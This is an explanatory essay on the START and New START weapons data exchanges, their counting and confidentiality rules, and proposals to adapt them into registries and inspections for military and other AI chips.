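# START and New START Data Exchanges as a Model for Declaring Military AI Compute

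## What were START and New START, and what is military AI compute?

START and New START were treaties that limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. Both also required the two governments to tell each other what weapons they held and where, to report changes within set times, and to admit inspectors to check. This exchange of data began in December 1994, lapsed for about fourteen months between the treaties, and continued until Russia suspended its part in 2023. Some researchers now propose it as a model for declaring the chips that armed forces and other government bodies use for artificial intelligence (AI).

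### The weapons and the limits

START is short for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Moscow on 31 July 1991, when each side had more than 10,000 warheads on its long-range missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union broke up later that year, leaving strategic weapons in four new states (Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan), and the treaty did not take effect until 5 December 1994. It expired on 5 December 2009.

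START gave each side seven years to come down to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers carrying no more than 6,000 warheads in total, with interim ceilings after three and five years (U.S. State Department, *START Treaty*). It also set limits within these totals, including a maximum of 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles and 1,100 on missiles on mobile launchers.

These totals covered three kinds of weapon. The U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, an annex to the treaty, defines an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) as a land-based missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometers. Its engines burn for a few minutes, and then it coasts along an arc to its target. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) flies the same way from a tube in a submarine's hull. Either kind of missile may carry several warheads, each inside a reentry vehicle, a cone that protects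 the warhead from heat as it falls back through the atmosphere. The annex defines a heavy bomber as one with a range of more than 8,000 kilometers, or one equipped for nuclear cruise missiles that fly more than 600 kilometers.

A launcher is the equipment that holds a missile and fires it. On land, it is a concrete silo, or a truck or railcar that can raise the missile upright. On a submarine, each tube is a launcher, so a submarine with 20 tubes has 20 launchers. A "deployed" missile is, roughly, one in a launcher at an operational base or on a submarine in service, rather than in storage or under repair.

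START's limit of 6,000 applied to "attributed" warheads, which were calculated by agreed rules rather than counted individually. The negotiators assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, in most cases the largest number that type had carried in tests, and each side multiplied that number by the launchers it could see. Bombers were counted more leniently. An American bomber that could carry 20 long-range cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

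Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it came into force on 5 February 2011. It had three ceilings, which both sides met by the deadline of February 2018:

- 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not
- 1,550 deployed warheads

The ceiling of 800 was meant to prevent what arms controllers call breakout. It included empty launchers because a country with hundreds of them in reserve could load them with stored missiles and quickly exceed the limits.

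New START also changed how the parties counted warheads. They now declared the number actually on their missiles and counted each bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the new warhead limit 74 percent below START's. The arithmetic is correct, but the two limits use different counting rules, so the percentage is only a rough guide to how many real warheads left service.

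New START had a ten-year term and could be extended once, by up to five years. The two governments agreed to the full five years on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have run out. It expired on 5 February 2026.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which came between START and New START, is useful mainly as a contrast. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads, but it had no definitions or counting rules, and the two sides counted differently. The United States included bomber weapons stored near their aircraft, while Russia did not. START had required new data every six months, but the Moscow Treaty called for a single report of the total, at the end of 2012. New START replaced it before then.

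### How the exchange fitted together

Each country already watched the other with its own satellites and other remote sensors, which the treaties call national technical means of verification. Both treaties barred each side from interfering with the other's sensors or concealing weapons from them in ways that impeded verification, although weather shelters and ordinary cover at missile bases remained legal. The Congressional Research Service says the parties to START expected to collect most of their information with these sensors.

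Analysts can use satellites to count silos and photograph submarines in port, but they cannot see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, and they will struggle to tell whether a missile on the road in May is the same one that left a factory in March. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that favors arms control treaties, argues that New START's cooperative measures supplied information and context that no other method could.

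Those measures had four main parts that worked together. A data base listed the numbers, types and locations of each side's weapons and facilities. Each missile and heavy bomber under New START had a unique identifier, usually its factory serial number. Notifications kept the data base up to date when something moved or changed. Each side could also carry out up to 18 inspections a year. For example, before a new solid-fuel missile left the Russian plant at Votkinsk, Russia had to give the United States at least 48 hours' notice, which allowed time to look by satellite. Russia had to notify the United States again when the missile reached its destination, and the data base then listed it there under its identifier. Months later, American inspectors at the site could read the identifier and compare it with the list. A stored missile found anywhere other than its listed location was a violation,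 even if Russia's totals were well inside the limits. To cheat, a side had to keep a hidden missile from being detected by any of these measures for as long as the missile existed.

### AI chips, data centers and compute

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. Most descend from graphics processors, which suit this work because they do many simple multiplications at once. Training adjusts the billions of numbers that make up a model to improve its outputs. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computation per answer than training does, but continues for as long as people use the model.

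One AI chip can do little at this scale, so owners install thousands of them in data centers, buildings that supply electricity, cooling and the fast connections that let many chips work on one problem.

"Compute" is the field's word both for this hardware and for the work it does, and the two are worth keeping apart. A leading chip of 2022, Nvidia's H100, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand of them running flat out for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would perform

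10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup> × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

Real training runs fall well short of this because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A hundred thousand chips could in principle do the same work in ten days. The number of chips therefore determines how fast a government can do a given AI task, but does not show what it has done or intends to do. A declaration modeled on START would cover the stock of hardware, much as the treaty data base covered missiles and not war plans.

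Military AI compute means the AI chips and data centers that a state's armed forces, intelligence services or other government bodies own or control. The definition extends beyond the armed forces because the same chip can translate documents for a welfare ministry or pick out targets for an air force, and switching between these jobs may take only a change of software.

Governments get compute in several ways, the simplest of which is to buy chips and run them in a government building with government staff. Often a contractor runs them instead, as with El Capitan, a large supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The US government owns the laboratory, and a private company manages it under contract. El Capitan was dedicated in January 2025 and has more than 44,000 AMD processors of a type suited to both scientific simulation and AI. It is mainly used to simulate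 nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the American stockpile. Whether it counts as AI compute depends on whether a declaration classifies compute by its chips or by its main use. Classifying it by chips seems safer, since the use can change quickly.

A government can also rent computing power. In December 2022 the US Defense Department announced cloud contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, worth up to $9 billion in total, for computing at every classification level from unclassified to top secret. Renting makes "control" harder to define. If a company sets aside a whole building for users with security clearances, the government clearly controls the chips in it, whoever owns them. But a military customer may also use a share of a commercial data center, and that share can grow or shrink within an hour. The START negotiators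 didn't need a rule for this because nobody rented ICBMs for short periods.

### Why declare it, and does anyone have to?

Declaring military AI compute could reduce uncertainty between rivals. A government that doesn't know how much compute a rival's armed forces have may plan for the worst and build to match, and the rival may do the same. Arms controllers made this argument about nuclear weapons, and some commanders agreed. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, testified in 2019 that New START's monitoring gave the United States a view into Russia's nuclear forces, and that its limits made the future size of those forces more predictable. Any limit on compute would also require a declaration first, because governments can't cap or reduce a quantity without an agreed starting figure. Chips are also easier to track than AI models, because they are physical objects with makers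 and serial numbers, while a model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

One objection to declaring military data centers is that the list could be used to choose targets for bombing or hacking. START partly addressed this worry by keeping the exact coordinates of sites from the public, but the other party still received them. Another objection is that even an accurate chip count would leave out the quality of the models and the skill of the people using them, so a government reassured about the number of chips might still worry about those.

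No published agreement in force in December 2026 requires a state to declare its military AI compute. The closest are two understandings that the United States and China reached in the autumn of 2026, but both fall well short of such a requirement. In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the White House version uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. An incident channel carries messages after something has gone wrong,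 whereas START's notifications mostly covered routine activities, and many had to arrive before the event.

Trump and Xi reached the second understanding when they met in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, neither government had explained how this would work, as Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The understanding concerns who makes decisions, so a state could comply fully without disclosing any of its chips.

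European rules do not fill the gap. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, does not cover national defense, and the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

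## Who has proposed declaring AI compute on the arms control model, and does the comparison hold?

Before 2023, researchers had drawn lessons for AI from nuclear arms control but had paid little attention to verification, or checking that states keep their commitments. Baker (2023) examined verification in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, covering the US–Soviet and US–Russian limits on missiles and bombers, the treaties that bar other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the bans on nuclear tests. Several later proposals use the same basic method, in which states declare their AI chips and others check those declarations. All of them aim mainly to prevent disasters from the most advanced AI, and they address military holdings only as part of that larger problem.

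### What the proposals take from the treaties

Baker borrows mainly the detailed declarations of START and New START, in which each side reported where its missiles and bombers were as well as how many it had. This detail makes lying harder. If Russia had reported only a national total, American analysts would have needed to know about many of its missile sites to prove the total false. With a site-by-site report, inspecting a single base could be enough to prove the report false.

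Baker sketches a similar system for chips. Each state would tell an international organization the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and would report the machines that make them. Owners could keep data-center chips only in factories, data centers, storage sites and destruction sites, or in transit between them. Foreign monitors might also watch the exits of chip factories, as American and Soviet monitors did at three missile assembly plants. The sketch is meant to show that familiar methods could work, and Baker says it is not a policy recommendation.

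A draft treaty follows START more closely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a ban on the largest training runs, led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. States would need to know where each other's chips are to enforce the ban, so each would submit a register within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. It would cover every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would update it at least every 90 days, about twice as often as START required new data. The draft's commentary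 cites START's confidential agreement on exchanging site coordinates and diagrams as a precedent.

The draft would let other states do more with declared information than START did. A state would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and then wait for approval, whereas New START gave neither side a veto over the other's movements. Scher and colleagues also want chips gathered into fewer places, partly so that other states could disable them if the owner broke the agreement. The draft allows cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort. One objection to declaring military data centers is that the list could help an enemy choose targets, and defense ministries would probably notice that the draft intends this use.

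In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. Their low-technology approach resembles START inspections. States would report their chips, and foreign inspectors would visit the data centers, count the chips and set up cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centers, because few companies make the chips and a hidden data center may be hard to find.

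*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on how chips are used than on how many there are. It divides verification into checking that declared uses are as described and checking that there are no large undeclared ones. Six largely independent sources of evidence would serve both purposes: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. START relied heavily on intelligence agencies but had no equivalent of the cable taps, because missiles, unlike chips, do not switch tasks from hour to hour.

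Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight such plans and found that seven included some form of chip registry. In their own scheme, states would declare their chips when they join an agreement. This would bring most existing chips under control, and searches would deal with any left out. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the searches the part most likely to fail.

### Whether they cover military chips

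Baker lists the need to regulate both governments and companies as a similarity between nuclear and AI verification, and the proposed chip accounts do not distinguish between owners. Scher and Thiergart assume that states will be involved in major future AI projects and that the likely cheater is a well-funded, skilled government. Baker and colleagues include military limits among the rules their methods could verify, but they consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, which excludes a small cluster that picks out targets for an air force. Koopmanschap and Barten sort facilities by size rather than owner, and they do not address sovereignty or how the United States and China would check each other.

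Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of their data centers. Their draft agreement keeps these sites on the register if they exceed the size threshold, but allows lighter inspection of the sensitive ones, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners. They concede that this different treatment could damage the agreement if other parties thought it unfair.

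START offers little support for this compromise of lighter rules for military data centers. Missile and submarine bases were among the most sensitive places in either country, and foreign inspectors visited them because the weapons were there. Lighter rules for military data centers would be a minor exception in a treaty covering all AI chips, but in a declaration of military AI compute they would apply to much of what the parties wanted to know.

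### Baker's conclusion and its conditions

Baker concludes that verifying rules on large-scale AI training could become about as hard as verifying nuclear arms control, but only after substantial preparation. Researchers would have to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's secrets, creating new security weaknesses or costing too much. States would also have to set up an initial, incomplete verification system, with powers flexible enough to close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. Baker calls these "tall orders" and describes the overall position as qualified optimism.

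The claim covers only AI development that needs thousands of specialized chips, and it assumes that inspectors could use mechanisms built into those chips. By its standard, a difficulty is manageable if states adopted a nuclear verification system that faced one at least as great, and the system worked.

Secrecy does not necessarily rule out declaring military AI compute. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while soft covers hid the warheads' design. Foreign inspectors can therefore get close to a secret without learning it, but someone still has to invent an equivalent of the covers for data centers.

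The cost of inspections also looks manageable. In 2019 and 2020 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, carried out about 2,900 inspections a year. Baker cites estimates of between 100 and 1,000 large data centers worldwide and calculates that inspecting AI chips would cost anywhere from less than the IAEA's work to ten times as much. Baker acknowledges that these figures are extremely rough, and companies have built many more data centers since.

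The remaining obstacle is the lack of any precedent or legal authority for inspecting AI chips. Nuclear verification began with the same problem and expanded in steps. The first US–Soviet agreements, in 1972, relied on national technical means alone because the Soviet Union, fearing spying, refused inspections. In 1987 the two countries accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles, and START extended them to the long-range weapons that mattered more.

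The nuclear record supports this argument, but START's verification was never tested against the large-scale cheating its designers feared most. Baker finds no known major failure in the systems that verified START, New START and the 1987 treaty. The United States detected a Russian missile banned by the 1987 treaty, though it did not accuse Russia until about five years after development began. Neither side is widely thought to have tried to keep far more strategic weapons than it was allowed, perhaps because good verification deterred them or perhaps because neither wanted to cheat on that scale.

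The preparations have not advanced far either. In 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that states could probably evade the monitoring methods that rely on chips and attached devices until researchers made substantial progress. A 2024 estimate had put secure mechanisms built into chips two to five years away. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on them.

This is a bigger problem for a ban on certain kinds of training than for a declaration of holdings. START inspectors needed to know that a missile existed, what type it was and whether it was where the data base listed it, but not where it was aimed. Similar checks on chips require access to the building and a reliable way to identify each chip. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if states allowed them. The comparison with START is therefore much stronger for declaring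 which chips a state has than for declaring how it uses them.

A declaration with no limits attached could serve as the incomplete first system that Baker recommends. But governments that started with military data centers would be taking the most sensitive step first. By contrast, the IAEA began with research reactors and only later covered all declared nuclear facilities, and inspectors saw intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

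### Most chips are civilian

Governments could list every weapon covered by START because they owned them all, but most AI chips belong to companies. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A declaration limited to military compute would leave most of these chips out, and in a crisis a government might take over commercial data centers or rent more of them. New START counted empty launchers to guard against this kind of hidden reserve, but commercial chips would be a much larger reserve and are already running.

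Proponents usually reply that inspectors have long dealt with civilian technology that has military uses. Nearly all states have declared their nuclear energy facilities to the IAEA, which monitors about 700 sites, many of them private. Baker says the nuclear-armed states also offered to accept IAEA checks on their own commercial plants, which eased fears that inspections would put other countries' industries at a disadvantage. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent in American law, a 1998 act of Congress that applied the international ban on chemical weapons to American companies. The register they propose would include every cluster above the threshold, whoever owned it, and would leave large data centers in private hands.

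This answers the objection for a treaty on all large clusters, but it does so by using the IAEA as its model instead of START. The objection still largely applies to a declaration of military compute alone, which could show how much compute a rival's armed forces use in peacetime but not how much they would have after a month of war.

### Chips lose their value within years

A missile can stay in service for decades, whereas Scher and colleagues put the typical life of an AI chip at only a few years. A register of chips would therefore change much faster than START's data base. A government that owned 100,000 chips and replaced each one after four years would retire about 68 chips a day and install as many new ones. By comparison, START allowed each side a total of 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers.

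Data-center operators could manage the volume of changes, since they have to keep track of their equipment anyway and could report in batches. Rapid replacement may even help. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, so a registry could record new chips at the factory. Within several years, most working chips would have been on record from the start, and a hoard hidden before the agreement would be a shrinking share of the total. Baker also suggests that inspectors could require owners to store old chips until they were unusable or obsolete, instead of watching them being destroyed.

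Scher and colleagues distrust this reasoning because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Better training methods also make old chips more useful. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, 1,000 hidden chips could do a training job that would have taken 81,000 at the start (3<sup>4</sup> = 81), provided that the chips still worked and their owner had kept up with the methods. Chips that are nearly worthless to a cloud company could therefore still be worth hiding, so a register should list old chips until someone has verified their destruction.

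### Holdings are unequal

The two sides had arsenals of similar size when they signed START, so equal limits made sense to both. AI chips are spread much less evenly. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the 20.2 million chips to China, or under 6 percent, according to figures reported by Koopmanschap and Barten. China's true share may be higher, because hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have unknown owners. These figures cover all chips, and the balance of military chips could differ.

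However, each side can declare what it has without having to match the other. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is far more unequal than any chip register would be, since it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all its other members. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the same training limits for every country, whatever its stock of chips, and gives the United States and China equal vetoes. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of their plan.

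The weaker side would still have a reason for secrecy. An honest declaration would show its rival how far behind it is, and the rival's uncertainty may be protecting it. China would have a further reason to hesitate. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and a Chinese list of serial numbers could show which restricted chips had reached China anyway and help American investigators find the sellers. The START parties didn't have this problem, because neither had bought its missiles from the other. An agreement could ban using the register to enforce export controls, but compliance would be hard to check.

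### Counting chips and measuring capability

A chip count is a weaker measure of what a state can do with AI than a missile count is of striking power, because AI capability also depends on algorithms, data and skilled people, and the algorithms are improving quickly. The threefold annual gain cited by Scher and colleagues may be too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Over three years, a threefold annual gain multiplies what a given chip can achieve in training by 27, and a sixfold gain multiplies it by 216. Two governments with identical registers could therefore differ by that much in what their chips can achieve if one had the latest methods and the other was three years behind.

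A strong model also doesn't need an especially large cluster. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. A cluster of ten thousand H100s, which would look modest on a register of national holdings, could perform that many in about nine days at 40 percent of its top speed.

The final training run is only part of the computing a developer does, though. Developers also use chips for experiments and to run the finished model for users. For armed forces, the number of chips limits how many copies of a model can work at once, which matters if they want AI to read every intercepted message or guide thousands of drones from a data center. With the same software, a side with ten times the chips can do about ten times as much of this work.

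START and New START did not measure striking power exactly either, since both counted bombers as carrying fewer weapons than they could. Both sides accepted this undercounting because the rules were clear and applied equally to each. A rule that counted chips by their rated speed could be just as clear, but it would become outdated sooner. New START kept the same three ceilings for 15 years. If training efficiency tripled every year, a fixed ceiling on chips would allow 243 times as much effective training after five years.

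Scher and colleagues would deal with this by restricting research into better algorithms and by allowing officials to change the treaty's thresholds at short notice. Restricting research would keep a chip count meaningful for longer, but governments would then have to monitor scientists as well as hardware, which START did not require. Without such restrictions, a declaration can still show whether a rival's armed forces have a thousand chips or a million, and whether the number is rising, but not whose AI is better.

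## What did the treaty data base list, and what would a compute data base list?

Most notifications under START and New START corrected an entry in the treaty's data base, and most inspections checked one. START's data base was in a Memorandum of Understanding with four sections of totals and ten annexes, A to J. New START's data base, in Part Two of its Protocol, had a similar sequence of categories. A data base for military AI compute could borrow much of this format, but it would need its own counting rules, because governments can rent chips and one chip may do fifteen times the work of another.

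### From national totals to single buildings

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged their first START data before they signed the treaty. The figures described their forces on 1 September 1990, eleven months before the signing. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the negotiators chose that date to give each side time to study the other's data. New START's timetable would suit a compute declaration better, because chips go out of date quickly. Its parties exchanged data within 45 days after the treaty took effect, and the figures had to be accurate as of the day it took effect.

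Both data bases began with national totals, then listed bases and other facilities with the number of missiles, launchers or bombers of each type there. They included places with no weapons ready for use, such as production plants, repair shops, storage depots and test ranges. They also included facilities that inspectors had no right to visit, and New START's list gave the name, location and coordinates of each of these. A defense ministry could likewise declare its most secret data center without letting foreigners in, but the other side would then have to check the entry by other means or trust it.

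Each side gave the latitude and longitude of its facilities, usually to the nearest minute, under the rules in the State Department's *Annex J Other Requirements*. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometers, which is precise enough to identify a base. If two similar places lay within a minute of each other, the owner added seconds. The owner also supplied a scale diagram of every site open to inspection. The diagram had to show every structure that was meant for declared items and large enough to hold one, unless the structure's entrances were too small for the item to fit through.

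The diagram rule worked because missiles are big. A server full of AI chips fits through an ordinary office door, so a rule based on size would cover almost every room on a military base. Electricity is a better criterion because a thousand H100s draw up to 700 kilowatts for the chips alone. A diagram could show every room with enough power and cooling to run more than an agreed number of chips.

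For each type of missile, START's technical annexes gave dimensions that inspectors could measure. They listed dimensions below two meters to the nearest centimeter and longer ones to the nearest ten centimeters. The parties also exchanged black-and-white photographs, each showing the object beside a gauge marked in half-meter bands. A compute data base would need a similar sheet for each type of chip, with a photograph and figures for speed, memory and power. Inspectors can't tell how fast a chip is by looking at it, so they would have to run an agreed test program or rely on the manufacturer's rating.

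The START forms used three agreed markings for entries without data. "NONE" meant that a country had no such item, a dash meant that the category did not apply to that country, and a blank meant that the data did not exist yet but would follow. A compute form would need the same distinctions. Otherwise, a ministry that left a line blank could later argue that it had never denied having the chips.

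Under START, either government could challenge the other's figures later, because accepting the data did not mean agreeing that it was true. The exception was the number of warheads assigned to each existing type of missile, which both sides agreed on. A compute agreement could similarly have the parties agree on how much compute to count for each type of chip, while each remained responsible for its own claim about how many chips it had.

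In the first START data, the Soviet list had 37 fixed test launchers, 12 more than the treaty would allow, and a dozen submarine tubes that the Soviet Union scrapped before the signing. The American names of two Soviet bombers were also swapped. A first compute declaration would probably contain more such problems, since few ministries have had to keep one list of chips spread across agencies and contractors.

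### What the public could see

In October 2022 Russia's Foreign Ministry published both countries' weapons totals for 1 September, according to TASS's *Russia, US exchanged weapons counts under New START Treaty in September* (2022). The totals came from the last six-monthly exchange before Russia suspended its participation in the treaty.

| 1 September 2022 | Russia | United States | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
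| Deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers | 540 | 659 | 700 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,549 | 1,420 | 1,550 |
| Launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not | 759 | 800 | 800 |

Russia declared 75 more warheads than in March, which put it one below its limit. The United States was at its limit for launchers and bombers.

Either government could freely publish these six figures and data about its own forces. To release anything else about the other side, it needed agreement in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the parties discussed problems with the treaty. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, coordinates, site diagrams and the unique identifiers of missiles and bombers had to stay confidential unless the commission agreed otherwise.

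START was more open than New START. It protected coordinates and diagrams, but the State Department gave the rest of the unclassified data, including Russia's, to anyone who asked. In *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, the nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen called the first six figures released under New START a step back in transparency. Russia's total had fallen since the last START data, and outsiders could no longer tell which missiles it had removed. The United States later published more about its own forces, including a breakdown by type of missile, launcher and bomber that Defense Daily covered.

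Outsiders could still check their estimates against the totals. Kristensen's team had estimated the American warhead count to within four, but its figure for warheads on Russian missiles was off by 122. Legislators, allies and countries outside the agreement could use public totals for military chips in the same way. Chip serial numbers would need at least as much protection as missile identifiers because they are valuable to export-control investigators. Site entries might also reveal a cloud company's government business to its competitors.

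### Why submarines under repair stayed on the home base's list

In one case the negotiators protected sensitive equipment by letting the data base list a weapon somewhere it was not. A missile submarine under repair in a shipyard was still listed at its home base. Listing it at the shipyard would have opened the yard to inspection, and the US government's analyses of both treaties explain that the submarine's owner could not have adequately protected sensitive equipment there. Both sides accepted the inaccurate entry because satellites and other remote sensors can generally monitor submarines. START also listed American submarines operating from Holy Loch, Scotland, at Charleston, South Carolina.

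A compute data base could do the same with chips sent away for repair, which would keep inspectors out of manufacturers' workshops. But satellites can't follow a crate of processors, so a country could explain several thousand missing chips by claiming they were away for repair. Negotiators could limit how many chips were away at one time and for how long. New START set both kinds of limit. It allowed 30 days for moving a stored missile between facilities, and it limited each side to ten test bombers because inspectors could not examine them.

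### How the treaties counted

The State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2009) shows that the United States had 5,576 attributed warheads under START on 1 January 2009. The total included 2,688 for 336 Trident II missiles, counted as eight warheads each, and 940 for 94 bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, counted as ten each.

Some of these warheads did not exist. The US Navy had converted four submarines, each with 24 missile tubes, to carry conventional cruise missiles. The Congressional Research Service explains that the tubes still counted because the Navy had not removed the missile compartments. These tubes seem to be the 96 Trident I launchers in the 2009 table, which added 576 warheads to the total. Missile silos that had been empty for months or years also counted as loaded because the United States had not destroyed them.

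New START counted actual reentry vehicles and gave conventional and nuclear ones the same value, so inspectors did not have to determine which type they were seeing. In February 2011 the United States declared 1,800 deployed warheads, less than a third of the 5,576 attributed to it under START two years earlier. Kristensen estimated that it then had about 1,950 available, including those stored at bomber bases. Most of the apparent drop therefore came from the change in counting rules.

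The negotiators agreed to count one warhead per bomber because neither country kept nuclear weapons on board from day to day, and an actual count would have been zero. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* defines a warhead as "a unit of account, not a physical item". Kristensen thought that fewer than half of the 144 American bombers in the 2011 count had nuclear missions, while their bases held up to 300 weapons. Both sides could still apply the rule without access to the weapons stores.

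The treaties also defined when a weapon began to count. In both, an ICBM counted once it first left its production plant. Under START, a new silo counted once builders had finished the excavation and concrete, or 12 months after they began to dig, whichever came first (Article III of the State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*). Under New START, a silo counted once builders had installed and closed its door. If a country stored a missile in stages, the first stage counted as the whole missile. A sealed launch canister counted as full once it left the plant where workers had loaded it. These rules made it hard to keep a weapon off the list by calling it unfinished or leaving it in pieces.

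### Choosing a unit for compute

The simplest unit of compute is a chip, but "chip" needs a definition. Nvidia's B200 has two large pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. When Nvidia presented its next generation of chips in 2025, it began counting each die as a separate processor, so it called a rack with 72 packages NVL144. A compute data base could follow the treaties' rule for missiles in stages, which was to name one component and count only that. The package is a sensible choice because inspectors could count packages without taking them apart.

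A plain count would still give very different chips equal weight. The table below compares four Nvidia chips using the company's ratings, rounded. Speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training. A "standard chip" is one H100.

| Chip | Trillion operations a second | Standard chips | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Maximum power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 310 | 0.31 | 2.0 | 400 |
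| H100 | 1,000 | 1 | 3.35 | 700 |
| H20 | 150 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 400 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 2.25 | 8.0 | 1,000 |

Counting in standard chips resembles START's attribution of warheads, because each type has a fixed value regardless of what a particular chip is doing that day. Counting in operations per second would give the same result on a different scale, since one standard chip is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Diplomats might prefer operations per second because that unit keeps an American product out of the treaty and won't sound dated once the H100 is out of use.

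The parties would have to specify the arithmetic used to rate a chip's speed as carefully as START specified where to measure a missile. Nvidia rates the B200 chip at about 9,000 trillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers, four times its speed with 16-bit numbers. Trained models can often run with 4-bit numbers. Some advertised ratings are twice as high because they assume that the chip can skip certain zeros.

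Arithmetic speed is also a poor measure of how well a chip does some kinds of work. Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China under American export limits. It has 15 percent of the H100's speed in the table, but it reads its memory faster, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can produce text from a trained model. A count in standard chips would understate what armed forces could do with H20s if they used them mainly to run models.

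Megawatts measure a building's power capacity rather than its chips. Outsiders can estimate this capacity from power lines and cooling equipment, and it would include halls that are ready for chips but still empty. However, power is a loose measure of computing, because a megawatt of B200s does about three times as many operations as a megawatt of A100s, and part of the supply goes to cooling and other equipment.

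Each state could list its chips in the data base by type and site, and an agreed table would give the speed, memory and power of each type. Either side could then calculate a total in any unit, and the parties could revise the table without recounting the chips. They would still need to choose a unit for published totals and for any limit.

Chips that a state designed for its own use would be harder to rate. START generally credited a new type of missile with the largest number of reentry vehicles that a missile of that type had released, or simulated releasing, in a flight test. The equivalent for a secret chip would be its fastest result in an agreed test, which the other side would have to watch. Until the test, the state could accept a high provisional rating.

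### The size threshold and the moment of counting

The threshold of 16 H100s in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues equals two ordinary servers. Applied to armed forces, it would cover many server rooms that matter little. A much higher threshold would encourage evasion. If only sites with at least 1,000 standard chips had to be listed, a ministry could put 900 in each of 40 buildings and leave out 36,000. An extra line in the national total for chips at sites below the threshold would largely solve this problem without requiring the ministry to give the location of every small room.

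A threshold would also exclude most chips inside drones, ships and vehicles. New START similarly defined a submarine-launched ballistic missile as having a range of more than 600 kilometers, a distance its negotiators chose to avoid limiting tactical naval weapons. The exclusion is harder to justify for chips, because ten thousand drones could together carry a good deal of computing power. But they can't easily pool it to train a large model, so they probably belong in a separate agreement, if in any.

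START counted missiles from the time they left the factory. This is harder to do for military chips, because most leave the factory as commercial products with no military owner. A declaration limited to military compute would therefore have to start when the government took control of the chips, either on delivery or on the day a rental contract gave it exclusive use.

Delivery dates are easy to manipulate. A ministry could pay for 10,000 chips and have the supplier store them until a crisis. To prevent this, the parties could adapt START's silo rule, with its 12-month deadline, and count chips on delivery or 90 days after payment, whichever came first. They would also need a rule for chips that a ministry sells to a university or company, since these would leave the military total while still working.

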